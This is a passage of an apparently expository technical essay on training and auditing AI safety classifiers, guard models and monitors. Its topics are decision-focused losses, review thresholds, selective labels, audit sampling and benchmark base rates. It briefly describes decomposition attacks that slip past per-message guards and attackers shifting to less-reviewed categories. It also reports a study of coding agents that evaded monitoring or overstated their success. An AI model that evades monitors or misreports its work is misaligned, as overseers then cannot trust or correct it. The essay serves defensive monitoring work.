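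Ordinary training minimises log loss, so it picks the code feature, which helps a little with a huge number of outputs. The review team needs the password feature. The operator can't fix this by changing the threshold, because the 500,000 outputs that involve code all have the same score. A classifier trained on the decision loss would use the password feature and catch nearly 40 times as many harmful outputs.

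This classifier is misspecified because it can use only one feature, and the true probability of harm depends on both. A larger classifier could use both, and ordinary training, with no information about the review team, would then be enough for it to find the 2,000 outputs.

### When ordinary training leads to better decisions

If the model can match the true relationship, ordinary training aims at the same answer as training directly on the decision loss, and it usually needs less data to get there. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a broad class of decisions with smooth, nonlinear losses. With a correct model and plenty of data, ordinary training is no more likely than training on the decision loss to exceed any given level of avoidable loss, which is the expected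 loss above that of the best possible decision. Its average avoidable loss is therefore no higher either. If the model is misspecified, the order reverses and training on the decision loss does at least as well.

For example, suppose a shop loses as much on each unsold unit as on each missed sale, so its best order is the median demand. The shop models demand as a bell curve with an unknown centre and a standard deviation of 20 units. With ordinary estimation, it uses the average of past demand as the centre and orders that amount. Decision-focused training instead leads it to order the amount that would have cost the least on past days, which is the median of past demand.

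If demand follows a bell curve, its average and median are the same, so both methods estimate the right number. But the median of a sample is noisier than the average, because it depends mostly on whether each day's demand was above or below a point, and little on how far. With a large sample, the median's mean squared error is about 57% greater. Near the best order, the avoidable cost grows with the square of the error, so it is also about 57% greater.

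A decision to review or release an output isn't smooth in this way, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But the expected loss from a review is linear in the probability of harm, and Hu, Kallus and Mao studied linear problems in 2022. According to a summary by Elmachtoub and colleagues, they found that with a correct model, ordinary estimation can approach the best decisions much faster than decision-focused training as data accumulate. Wan and Liu infer from this result that decision-focused methods are mainly useful when the model is misspecified.

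Mo Liu's tutorial attributes the difference to the information that the decision loss discards. In the running example, outputs with predicted probabilities of 0.1% and 0.9% both fall below the 1% review threshold. The decision loss is the same for both, so training on it doesn't teach the model to distinguish them, even though what the model learns about one kind of output might help it judge others. Discarding this information is useful when the model can't get everything right, but otherwise it is wasteful.

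### Models that are slightly wrong

No real model is exactly correct, so the choice depends on how wrong it is and how much data there is. Suppose the shop's demand is slightly lopsided, with an average 2 units above the median. Ordinary estimation will then order about 2 units too many however long the shop collects data. With n days of data, the mean squared errors are roughly

- 400/n + 4 for ordinary estimation
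- 628/n for decision-focused training.

Ordinary estimation is better for about the first 57 days, and decision-focused training is better after that. If the average is only half a unit above the median, decision-focused training becomes better after about 900 days.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of this trade-off. If the model's error is small compared with the noise in the data, ordinary estimation has the lowest avoidable loss. If the error is large by comparison, decision-focused training does better. When the two are about equal, either can do better, because ordinary estimation has less variance and decision-focused training has less bias.

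The kind of error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that some model errors barely affect the decision. For example, if the shop's demand is symmetrical but has a few more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, the average still equals the median, so ordinary estimation still targets the right order.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares decision-focused training with ordinary estimation when data is limited. If the model is misspecified, neither approach can reduce avoidable loss below a certain level, however much data it has, and that level is at least as high for ordinary estimation as for decision-focused training. When the model is only slightly wrong, decision-focused training is very likely to do better than ordinary estimation's level, but ordinary estimation seems to protect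 better against very large losses. A safety team might reasonably care more about avoiding a rare, very bad training run than about a small improvement in the typical one.

### Are safety classifiers misspecified?

Large guard models and transcript monitors have billions of parameters and can represent very complicated patterns, which is a reason to expect ordinary training to be enough. Poor calibration doesn't necessarily count against this, because it is often easy to fix. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports calibration errors between 6% and 28% for 18 guard models, and errors below 2.5% in most cases after recalibration. Much of the error therefore came from the scale of the scores, which an operator can correct without retraining. However, a guard with good average calibration may still rank outputs poorly near the review threshold.

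Missing information can also look like misspecification. A guard that reads one message at a time can't detect a decomposition attack, even if it gives the correct probability of harm for each message by itself. Training it on a decision loss wouldn't supply the missing context. The operator would have to give it the whole conversation.

The case for decision-focused training is stronger for probes. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, so, like the classifier with one feature, it may have to get some distinctions wrong to get others right. Probes also take little compute to retrain, which makes experiments with different losses practical.

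However, a probe may have thousands of activations as inputs and only a few hundred labelled examples. A weighted sum of that many inputs can usually fit any labels, so many different probes will make perfect decisions on the training data. Their decision loss will all be zero, so it can't be used to choose between them, although some will do much better than others on new outputs. The difficulty here is noise, which favours ordinary training with a limit on the size of the weights.

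Changes in traffic further complicate the choice. A correct model remains correct when the mix of inputs changes, as long as similar outputs are as likely to be harmful as before. A misspecified model fits the mix it trained on, so a new mix can make it worse under either kind of training. Decision-focused training might suffer more, because it concentrates on outputs near the old threshold, and different outputs may be near the new one. If the base rate changes but harmful outputs still look the same, an operator with calibrated probabilities can correct them with a formula, but a model trained only to make one decision may not provide such probabilities.

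Companies can reduce the noise by generating thousands of synthetic attacks, but this makes the training data less like real traffic. Decision-focused training seems best suited to a small probe with many realistic labelled examples, and is probably least suited to a large guard model with a few hundred confirmed cases.

### Combining the two losses

A model can also be trained on both losses at once. The prediction loss is meant to keep training stable while the decision loss improves the model's decisions. The simplest way to combine them is to add them with fixed weights, but *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can fail. On a budget allocation problem, the prediction loss's gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as the decision loss's, and the two often pointed in conflicting directions.

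Suppose the gradient of the prediction loss is 100 times as long as the gradient of the decision loss, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. If the training program adds them, the sum points almost the same way as the longer one. A step based on that sum lowers the prediction loss but raises the decision loss, which the training is supposed to reduce.

Jeon and colleagues scale both gradients to a length of 1 before adding them. The result points halfway between them, at 60 degrees to each, so a small enough step lowers both losses. They set its length to the geometric mean of the original lengths, which would be 10 if those were 100 and 1. In one version, the direction stays halfway throughout training. In another, it gradually turns towards the gradient of the decision loss, because they reason that accurate predictions help most at the start.

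They prove that the halfway version settles at a point where no small change to the model would improve both losses. In experiments on three optimisation problems, their approach reached a lower decision loss than other methods and trained more steadily. None of these problems involved finding rare harmful outputs. A safety team trying this method would also need a suitable stand-in for the decision loss, because the decision loss has zero gradient almost everywhere and SPO+ leads to the wrong threshold for rare harms.

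### A test on fraud, credit, marketing and customer loss

The closest direct comparison comes from business data. *A new perspective on classification*, by Toon Vanderschueren and colleagues, uses 14 datasets: seven on credit scoring, three on fraud, two on direct marketing and two on customers who might leave. In each, a company can act on only some of its cases and doesn't know in advance how many. For instance, a bank's fraud team may have more investigators on some days than on others.

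The researchers assumed a median capacity of 100 cases, with a wide spread. Under their assumptions, the team has about a 99% chance of reaching the 10th case on its list, a 50% chance of reaching the 100th and a 1% chance of reaching the 1,000th. Writing wᵢ for the chance of reaching position i and rᵢ for the payoff from acting on the case placed there, the expected profit from a ranking is

Σ wᵢrᵢ.

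This has the same form as a standard score for search engines, which gives more credit for relevant results near the top of the page. The researchers could therefore use LambdaMART, an established method for training search rankings. It compares pairs of cases and weights each pair by how much swapping the two would change the score. Swapping the 10th case with the 1,000th counts far more than swapping the 2,000th with the 3,000th, which hardly changes the score.

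The study used four models, each built from many small decision trees. Two were classifiers, one trained for accuracy and one to minimise the expected cost of its decisions. The other two were LambdaMART rankers, one trained on outcomes alone and one on payoffs. Expected precision is the precision among the cases the team is likely to reach. All figures are averages over the 14 datasets.

| Model | Average precision | Expected precision | Expected profit |
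|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.942 | 0.496 | 0.212 |
| Cost-sensitive classifier | 0.908 | 0.587 | 0.294 |
| Ranker trained on outcomes | 0.937 | 0.656 | 0.247 |
| Ranker trained on payoffs | 0.934 | 0.609 | 0.359 |

The ordinary classifier had the best average precision, a common measure that covers the whole list, but the worst expected precision and profit. The ranker trained on outcomes had a higher profit than the ordinary classifier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The ranker trained on payoffs also had the highest profit averaged over every possible capacity, but its lead over the two classifiers on that measure wasn't significant.

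The rise in profit from 0.212 to 0.359 combines the effect of training with the effect of taking the amount at stake into account. The ordinary classifier seems to have ranked cases by probability alone, since its rankings had almost no correlation with the payoffs (−0.04). A bank could fix this without retraining, by multiplying each probability of fraud by the amount at stake. Vanderschueren and colleagues don't report results for that method, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from training.

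Expected precision gives a cleaner comparison, because payoffs don't affect it. The ordinary classifier and the ranker trained on outcomes used the same labels and the same kind of trees, so most of the gain from 0.496 to 0.656 should come from the training objective. A new threshold couldn't have produced this gain, because both models had the same review capacity and differed only in how they ordered the cases. This is the best evidence here that training for a limited review capacity can improve on ordinary training.

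Two oddities make it less convincing. The models trained on costs had better expected precision than the ordinary classifier, although they weren't trained to maximise it, which suggests that the ordinary classifier was a weak baseline. The average precision of 0.942 also looks too high for the rarer outcome when only about half of the top-ranked cases were positive. It may have been calculated for the more common outcome instead, in which case it doesn't show that the wrong model scored best on the usual measure.

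The cost-sensitive classifier may have earned less than the ranker trained on payoffs because its loss is linear in the score. The best score for each case is therefore either 0 or 1, so training does little to rank the most promising cases against one another.

The results may not carry over to AI outputs, since only two of the 14 datasets, both on fraud, had a base rate below 1%. LambdaMART's computing time also grows with the square of the number of cases. In the running example, one day's outputs contain 999 million pairs of one harmful and one harmless output, so a company would have to train on a sample.

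### Training for a fixed capacity

*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) separates the effects of threshold and training more clearly. The goal is to detect as many rare cases as possible when a team can check only a fixed share of all cases. The best rule is again to rank cases by their true probability of being one of the rare cases and flag them from the top until the capacity is full. If a classifier's scores already put cases in that order, only the threshold needs to change.

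Their most striking result came from changing only the threshold. They used records of 25,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, resampled so that 2% would default, and the bank could check 6% of customers. A random forest with the standard threshold found about 0.16% of the defaults. The same kind of model with a threshold that filled the bank's capacity found about 30%, or 187 times as many.

The original threshold performed extremely poorly, though. Among 10,000 customers, 200 would default and the bank could check 600. The original threshold flagged so few customers that it found less than one defaulter on average, whereas checking 600 customers at random would find 12. The adjusted threshold found about 60. That is five times as many as random checking, which is a more informative comparison than the one with the original threshold.

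An operator can also choose a model's settings based on review capacity, without changing its training loss. Fraiman and Fraiman tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which scores a customer based on the most similar past customers. Choosing the number of neighbours by how many defaults the bank would catch worked better than choosing it by accuracy and then moving the threshold. The advantage was largest when defaults were rarest. But accuracy is a poor way to choose settings for a rare outcome, and choosing by log loss might have reduced the difference.

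They then changed the model itself. A support vector machine scores a new case by comparing it with selected training examples, called support vectors. The ordinary version had about 100. The capacity-aware version starts with none and, at each step, adds the one that most increases the number of defaults caught within the bank's capacity, up to a limit of 30. In most settings, it did better than the ordinary version with an adjusted threshold, and its advantage grew as the capacity increased.

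Both steps helped, but the evidence for the training step is weaker because it comes from one dataset and from support vector machines that the researchers deliberately did not tune. A bank with a well-tuned ordinary model might have gained less from that step.

### Experiments on AI outputs

Researchers have tried learned escalation, jointly tuned thresholds and routing between detectors on AI safety tasks, but none of the experiments below trained a safety classifier on a decision loss. It is unclear whether any AI company has done so in production. Some of the experiments improve how a system ranks its cases, while others only make better use of existing scores.

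In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong, so that a person can check it. The predictor is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Its inputs include the language model's probabilities for its possible answers, its stated confidence and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised their estimate of total cost. They also tried weighting the classes by cost during training, but picked the final settings by F1.

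The test used about 900 text decisions by GPT-4o mini, 150 of which were wrong. The best simple method, which used the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest answers, sent 331 decisions to human reviewers. The learned model sent 148. The reported F1 scores imply that the simple method caught about 117 of the wrong decisions and the learned model about 105, with fewer than half the reviews. AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.93. Since AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, the learned model must have ranked the decisions better, most likely because it had more signals to work with.

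Bachar and colleagues report that this cut costs from $132 to $38, but their formula seems to count each caught mistake twice, by leaving out its cost and then subtracting it as well. Counting each catch once reduces the saving from 71% to a little over 40% and brings the total close to the $127 cost of trusting the language model every time. Reviews save little here because the researchers set the cost of a mistake at only about 1.6 times the cost of a review. At that ratio, a review is worthwhile only when the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong.

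On 1,500 short videos, the learned model helped with GPT-4o mini, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. A model that learns when to escalate may therefore need to be tested separately for each language model and kind of content.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) studied thresholds alone in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. Jev is a model that answers a developer's yes-or-no question with a probability, and they used it to block harmful prompts. They compared a single threshold with a tiered system that blocks the highest-scoring prompts, answers the lowest-scoring ones, and checks the answers to those in between. Jev also checked those answers, so no person was involved. The test had 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones.

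| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| Tiered, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Single threshold, 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| Tiered, tuned thresholds | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

At the same refusal rate, moving the single threshold worked better than adding a second stage with untuned thresholds. Tuning all three thresholds together worked best, but the researchers chose those thresholds on the test prompts. Joint tuning also raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, from 0.9351 to 0.9512. The best single threshold reached 0.9485.

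The small remaining advantage disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned the thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Both systems answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones, and the tuned tiered system didn't check any answers. The refusal rate exceeded the 10% limit set during tuning. An excess of that size could easily be chance, because the test had only about 100 harmless prompts, and choosing even one threshold well takes more labelled examples than this.

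Other systems use scores to decide which cases go to a larger model. In *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a guard with 2 billion parameters classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a guard with 8 billion. After recalibration, the pair came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and used 55% less compute. Calibration matters here because the small guard's confidence determines which cases are passed on. But when harm is rare, a small drop in accuracy could still seriously reduce safety.

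Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, do train a model to make this choice. Their system, SCOUT, checks for prompt injections with a set of lightweight detectors. A small language model uses each detector's results on similar past inputs to predict whether that detector will be right on the new input and how long it will take. SCOUT runs the detectors that are predicted to be right, and escalates to GPT-4o if they disagree too much.

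The training rewards correct predictions about the detectors, so it doesn't account for how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The operator can adjust that balance only afterwards, through the amount of disagreement that triggers an escalation. On a benchmark of 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs, the results were:

| System | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Accuracy | Total time |
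|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 2.1% | 92.4% | 656 seconds |
| SCOUT, main setting | 6.3% | 7.2% | 93.3% | 395 seconds |
| SCOUT, fastest setting shown | 10.6% | 20.5% | 85.1% | 87 seconds |

SCOUT's main setting missed 14 fewer attacks than GPT-4o and raised about 10 more false alarms. That is worthwhile on a benchmark where more than half of the inputs are attacks. If the same rates held in the running example, SCOUT would catch 55 more harmful outputs a day but raise about 51,000 more false alarms, or more than 900 for each extra harmful output caught. A team willing to do at most 100 reviews to prevent one harm should therefore prefer GPT-4o, even though SCOUT is faster and more accurate on the benchmark.

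## How can decision loss be estimated when harm is rare and most outputs are never checked?

A review log has verdicts only for the outputs that a person read. It therefore includes a classifier's false alarms but not its misses, which may account for most of the decision loss.

Each day, classifier A raises about 500 false alarms and misses 400 harmful outputs. With the running example's error weights, the false alarms add 500 to the decision loss and the misses add 39,600. The log records only the false alarms, so it contains about 1% of A's loss. For classifier B, it contains 4,995 of a total loss of 14,895. Someone who compared the two classifiers from their logs would conclude that A's loss is a tenth of B's, when it is almost three times as large.

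### Selective labels

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a name from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical testing, hiring, lending and social media moderation among the fields where it occurs. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money. Lenders have long used "reject inference", in which they estimate whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The other common approach is to treat the labelled cases as the whole population, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns can be highly misleading.

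An AI company can still obtain missing verdicts by reading the transcripts it kept, although this is expensive. A bank cannot do the same for applicants it refused, because nobody can find out whether they would have repaid.

If people choose which extra outputs to read using information that nobody recorded, such as a hunch, adjusting for the recorded features can't remove the bias, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. Staff reports, which OpenAI used to check its monitor, have this weakness. Another remedy uses disagreements among human decision-makers. Lenient ones approve some cases that strict ones would have turned away, so the outcomes of those cases can be observed. A single classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't provide this variation.

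The same bias can affect the development of a monitor. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, the judge found severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions and severely overstated success in 1.8%. The researchers compared the judge with a small hand-labelled set, but they refined it mainly by rechecking the sessions it had flagged as severe. Such rechecking removes false alarms but does little to find misses, so the true rates may be higher.

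### A uniform random audit

The simplest remedy is to have people read a random sample of released outputs and scale up the number of harmful ones they find. Classifier A releases about 998,900 outputs a day. If auditors read a random 2,000 of them, each harmful output they find represents about 500 harmful outputs released that day.

But they should expect to find only 0.8 misses a day. On about 45% of days, they would find none and estimate that A misses nothing. On a day when they found one, they would estimate 499 misses and a loss from those misses of about 49,400. Finding none would let them conclude, with 95% confidence, only that A misses no more than about 1,500 harmful outputs, which is more than the total number in the example.

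Random audits work much better when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether researchers understand work that AI did for them. If researchers would fail the test on 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. It takes about 11,500 random audits to have the same chance of finding at least one of A's misses.

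Estimating the number of misses takes far more audits. When harm is rare, the precision depends almost entirely on k, the number of harmful outputs the auditors find. As a share of the estimate, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k. A margin of 20% needs k to be about 96, and finding 96 harmful outputs takes about 240,000 audits. A team that reads 2,000 outputs a day and does nothing else would need 120 days. Each audit adds 1 to the loss and prevents an expected harm of only 0.04, so nearly all of its value comes from improving the estimate.

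### Auditing more heavily near the threshold

Auditors can find more misses by looking where they are likely to be:

1. Give every released output i a chance aᵢ of selection. Make it higher for outputs that scored just below the threshold, but never zero.
2. Draw the sample at random with those chances, and record them.
3. Have a person read each selected output, and set yᵢ to 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not.
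4. Count each harmful output 1/aᵢ times.

If reviewers read every flagged output and make no mistakes, the estimate is

decision loss = r × false alarms + (eh − r) × Σ yᵢ/aᵢ,

where the sum covers the audited outputs. The weights correct for the uneven sampling. A harmful output with a 3% chance of selection counts about 33 times when the auditors draw it and zero times otherwise, which averages out at 1.

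Suppose 300 of A's 400 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring released outputs, and the other 100 are spread over the remaining 988,900. The table compares four ways to use 2,000 audits a day.

| Audits near the threshold | Audits of the rest | Harmful outputs found per day | Total audits for a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (uniform) | 1,980 | 0.8 | 240,000 |
| 300 | 1,700 | 9.2 | 81,000 |
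| 1,800 | 200 | 54 | 600,000 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 60 | never |

The second plan is close to the best possible and needs about a third as many audits as uniform sampling, though 85% of its audits still go to low-scoring outputs. In the third plan, a single miss found among the low-scoring outputs would count as almost 5,000, so the estimate varies widely from day to day. The last plan's estimate would settle at 300 misses however long the plan ran.

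The saving depends on how well the classifier's scores predict its mistakes. If 360 of the 400 misses were near the threshold, about 40,000 audits would be enough. Some evidence suggests that many misses have borderline scores. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. Its main count left out skills that the classifier scored between 0.4 and 0.6. When people reviewed 50 of these, they found real vulnerabilities in 22, and experts disagreed about another nine.

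### Audit sampling in practice

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps low-scoring items in the draw. The system uses the score only to choose items, not to decide whether they break the rules. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

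A sample with more violations doesn't give a proportionally more precise estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by risk score nearly quadrupled the share of violations in the sample, from 0.5% to 1.9%. It narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, about as much as collecting 3.4 times as many labels would have. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimates unbiased. An operator can therefore use a classifier's own scores to plan an audit of that classifier, even if the scores are poor.

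Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a combination of two methods. They divided cases into groups, gave each group a share of the labels in proportion to its size, and favoured suspicious scores within each group. On a private dataset where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels gave these results:

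| Sampling method | Efficiency compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| Groups only | 2.6 times |
| Scores only | 4.2 times |
| Groups and scores | 6.3 times |

With 2,500 labels, using scores alone did about as well as the combination. On a small breast cancer dataset, using scores alone was slightly worse than random sampling, and adding groups corrected this. A sixfold reduction would cut the audit of classifier A from 240,000 outputs to about 40,000. But A's misses are 0.04% of the outputs it releases, a tenth of the error rate in that test, so the result may not hold for A.

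### Using a model as the auditor

Pinterest can afford so many labels because a language model does most of the labelling, at about 5% of the cost of human review. The main problem is then the model's false alarms. Suppose an auditing model catches 90% of the harmful outputs that A released and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. If it read all 998,900 released outputs, it would report about 1,360 misses, when the true number is 400.

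Dobi and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (R − f),

where f is the auditor's false-positive rate and R its recall. This gives the right answer here, but only if the operator knows f very precisely. An error of 0.02 percentage points in f changes the estimate by about 220 misses, and measuring f that precisely takes about 96,000 harmless outputs that people have checked.

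Reviewing would take less work if people read only the outputs that the auditing model flags. A model that read 270,000 released outputs would flag about 370, of which 97 would be harmful, so people would read about 370 outputs instead of 240,000. The operator would then divide the number of harmful outputs found by the auditor's recall on harm that the classifier missed. That recall is hard to know because two similar models probably miss many of the same harmful outputs. If the true recall were 45% and the operator assumed 90%, the estimate would be half the real number of misses. To check the assumed recall, people would still need to audit some outputs that neither model flagged.

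### Correcting a benchmark for the base rate

An operator can also estimate misses without auditing by using recall from a benchmark. If A catches 60% of the harmful items on a benchmark and reviewers confirm 600 harmful outputs a day, the estimate is 600 × 0.4/0.6 = 400 misses a day. If A's recall on real traffic were 30%, the actual number would be 1,400.

Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over from a benchmark to real traffic, but precision and decision loss can't, because they depend on the base rate π:

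- precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)
- decision loss per output = π(1 − R)(eh − r) + (1 − π)Fr,

where R is the classifier's recall and F its false-positive rate. The table applies these formulas to classifier B, which has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

| Base rate | Precision | Decision loss per million outputs | Share of loss from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 4,952,500 | 0.05% |
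| 1% | 64.5% | 103,950 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 15.3% | 14,895 | 34% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 5,990 | 83% |

B's false alarms make up a third of its loss in use, but they hardly affect its loss on a benchmark where half the items are harmful. An engineer who used that benchmark to improve B would have almost no reason to reduce them. Since companies rarely know the base rate exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible rates.

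Probabilities need a similar correction. If the classifier is calibrated on a benchmark with base rate π and real traffic has base rate π′, then

corrected odds = stated odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

On a benchmark where 10% of items are harmful, the running example's 1% threshold corresponds to a stated probability of about 53%.

When a benchmark covers several kinds of harm, each needs its own correction. For each kind, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a collection of real conversations. On the benchmark, the model refused sexual content about as often as violence and extremism, but the estimated frequency of failures was about ten times as high for sexual content because users ask for it far more often.

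All of these corrections assume that the benchmark has the same mix of harmful outputs as real traffic, and the same mix of harmless ones. Suppose B catches every blunt request for help with a crime and 40% of attacks that build up slowly. If the benchmark has five blunt requests for each slow attack, B's recall is 90%. If real traffic has the opposite mix, its recall there is 50%. B then misses 500 harmful outputs a day instead of 100, and its decision loss is 54,495, but correcting only for the base rate would still give 14,895.

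A classifier's error rates can vary widely with the kind of input. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a detector built for prompt injections caught none of the plainly harmful requests and 8% of the injections hidden in material that the model reads. With one prompt, a language-model judge wrongly flagged 41% of a general set of harmless prompts and 91% of harmless emails. An operator who knows the mix of inputs can reweight the error rates by category, but not for a kind of harm that the benchmark leaves out.

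### Choosing a threshold on the test data

Operators with few harmful examples may use the same examples to choose a threshold and to report how well it works. This makes the classifier look better than it is, because the threshold fits chance patterns in that sample.

Suppose a test set contains 20 harmful outputs, and the operator sets the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one. Recall on the test set is 100%. The 20 scores divide the scale into 21 intervals. A new harmful output's score is equally likely to fall in any of them, and only the lowest interval is below the threshold, so recall on new outputs averages 20/21, or about 95%. In the running example, that means about 48 misses a day and a decision loss of about 4,700, compared with a test estimate of zero. With only five harmful examples, the average recall would be 83%. The remedy is to test the chosen threshold on fresh outputs,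 just as testing the tuned guardrail on prompts it hadn't seen showed that its advantage disappeared.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, simulated how many labels it takes to choose a confidence threshold safely. Jev, the same model that the guardrail used, picked the better of two answers. If its confidence was below the threshold, the pair went to GPT-6, a stronger and much more expensive model. The threshold was meant to send as few pairs as possible to GPT-6 while losing no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for every pair.

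They compared two ways of choosing. The point rule takes the lowest threshold whose measured loss on the labelled pairs is within two points. The lower-bound rule requires

d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where d is the average difference in accuracy between the combined system and GPT-6, s is the standard deviation of that difference across pairs, and n is the number of labelled pairs. They drew labelled pairs at random from a pool of 1,850, chose a threshold, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 2,000 times.

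| Rule | Labelled pairs | Draws that lost more than two points |
|---|---|---|
| Point rule | any number tested | 40–50% |
| Lower-bound rule | 96 or 192 | about 5% |
| Lower-bound rule, separate threshold for each benchmark | 96 | 0.6% |
| Lower-bound rule, separate threshold for each benchmark | 192 | 0.1% |

More labels didn't fix the point rule, because it is designed to use the whole two-point allowance. Most of the pairs drawn were also easy, so the chosen threshold was often too low for the harder benchmark.

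Li and colleagues then ran the lower-bound rule live on two new sets of problems, using 100 labelled pairs for each. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on both sets, but it sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. Jev alone was wrong on about a quarter of these pairs, so 100 labelled pairs would include roughly 25 mistakes to learn from. In the running example, 100 random outputs would have only about a 10% chance of including a harmful one.

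Other methods aim for a formal guarantee. Li and colleagues cite Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) and Jung and colleagues (2025). These methods usually calculate an upper limit on the risk at each threshold and accept only a threshold whose limit is below a target. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that a threshold misses at most 5% of harmful outputs. If the operator fixes the threshold in advance, 59 harmful examples are enough, provided the classifier flags every one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If the operator picks from 20 thresholds, the simplest correction allows each a 0.25% chance of error, which raises the number of examples to 117. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the safest and stopping at the first failure, makes this correction unnecessary.

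A guarantee like this holds only if future harmful outputs resemble the sample. Planted attacks could easily supply 117 examples, but the guarantee would then cover only outputs that resemble planted attacks.

### People who respond to the classifier

Past traffic also becomes a worse guide if people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. Strategic classification studies people who alter a classifier's inputs to get a favourable result. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a special case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it later receives. Repeated retraining can keep up with such changes only under certain conditions.

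Operations researchers study a similar problem in security games, where a defender divides limited guards or patrols among several targets and an attacker responds. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, use a common model of an imperfectly rational attacker. The chance of an attack on target i is proportional to

exp(w·cᵢ + φᵢ),

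where cᵢ is the chance that the target has a guard, w is a negative number for how strongly guards deter attacks, and φᵢ is how attractive the target is.

The same model shows why past losses can mislead a review team. Suppose reviewers read a quarter of the outputs in each of two categories, and 60% of attacks are in the first. They catch 25% of all attacks. On past traffic, reading half of the first category and none of the second would catch 30%. But if w is −4, the value in the researchers' simulations, many attackers would switch to the second category. Only 17% of attacks would remain in the first, and reviewers would catch about 8% of all attacks.

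Perrault and colleagues apply decision-focused learning to these games by training the model of the attacker to improve the defender's expected outcome. In one of their examples, a defender has one guard for three equally important targets, which the attacker values at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The best plan splits the guard's time between the first two. An estimate of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leads to that plan, although it is badly wrong about the third target. An estimate of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 is much closer to the truth, but it leads the defender to move some of the guard's time to the third target, which raises the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 53%.

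They also tested the approach on recorded choices by people who had played the attacker. The models trained on the defender's outcome had 2% to 20% higher prediction error than a tuned model trained for accuracy, but they usually led to a better defence. Across training sets with different numbers of attacks, the largest improvement in the defender's outcome was 28% in games with eight targets and 66% in games with 24. The difference was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with eight. In simulations, the accuracy-trained models caught up as the data increased. The outcome-trained models made smaller errors on the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger errors on the others.

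This training requires an estimate of how attackers would respond to defences that nobody has tried. Perrault and colleagues could make that estimate because they already knew w, the attackers' sensitivity to the defence. A defender can estimate w only by varying the defence and observing how attacks change. An AI company that has always used one threshold hasn't done this. The company also sees only the attacks it catches, so selective labels would distort its estimate.

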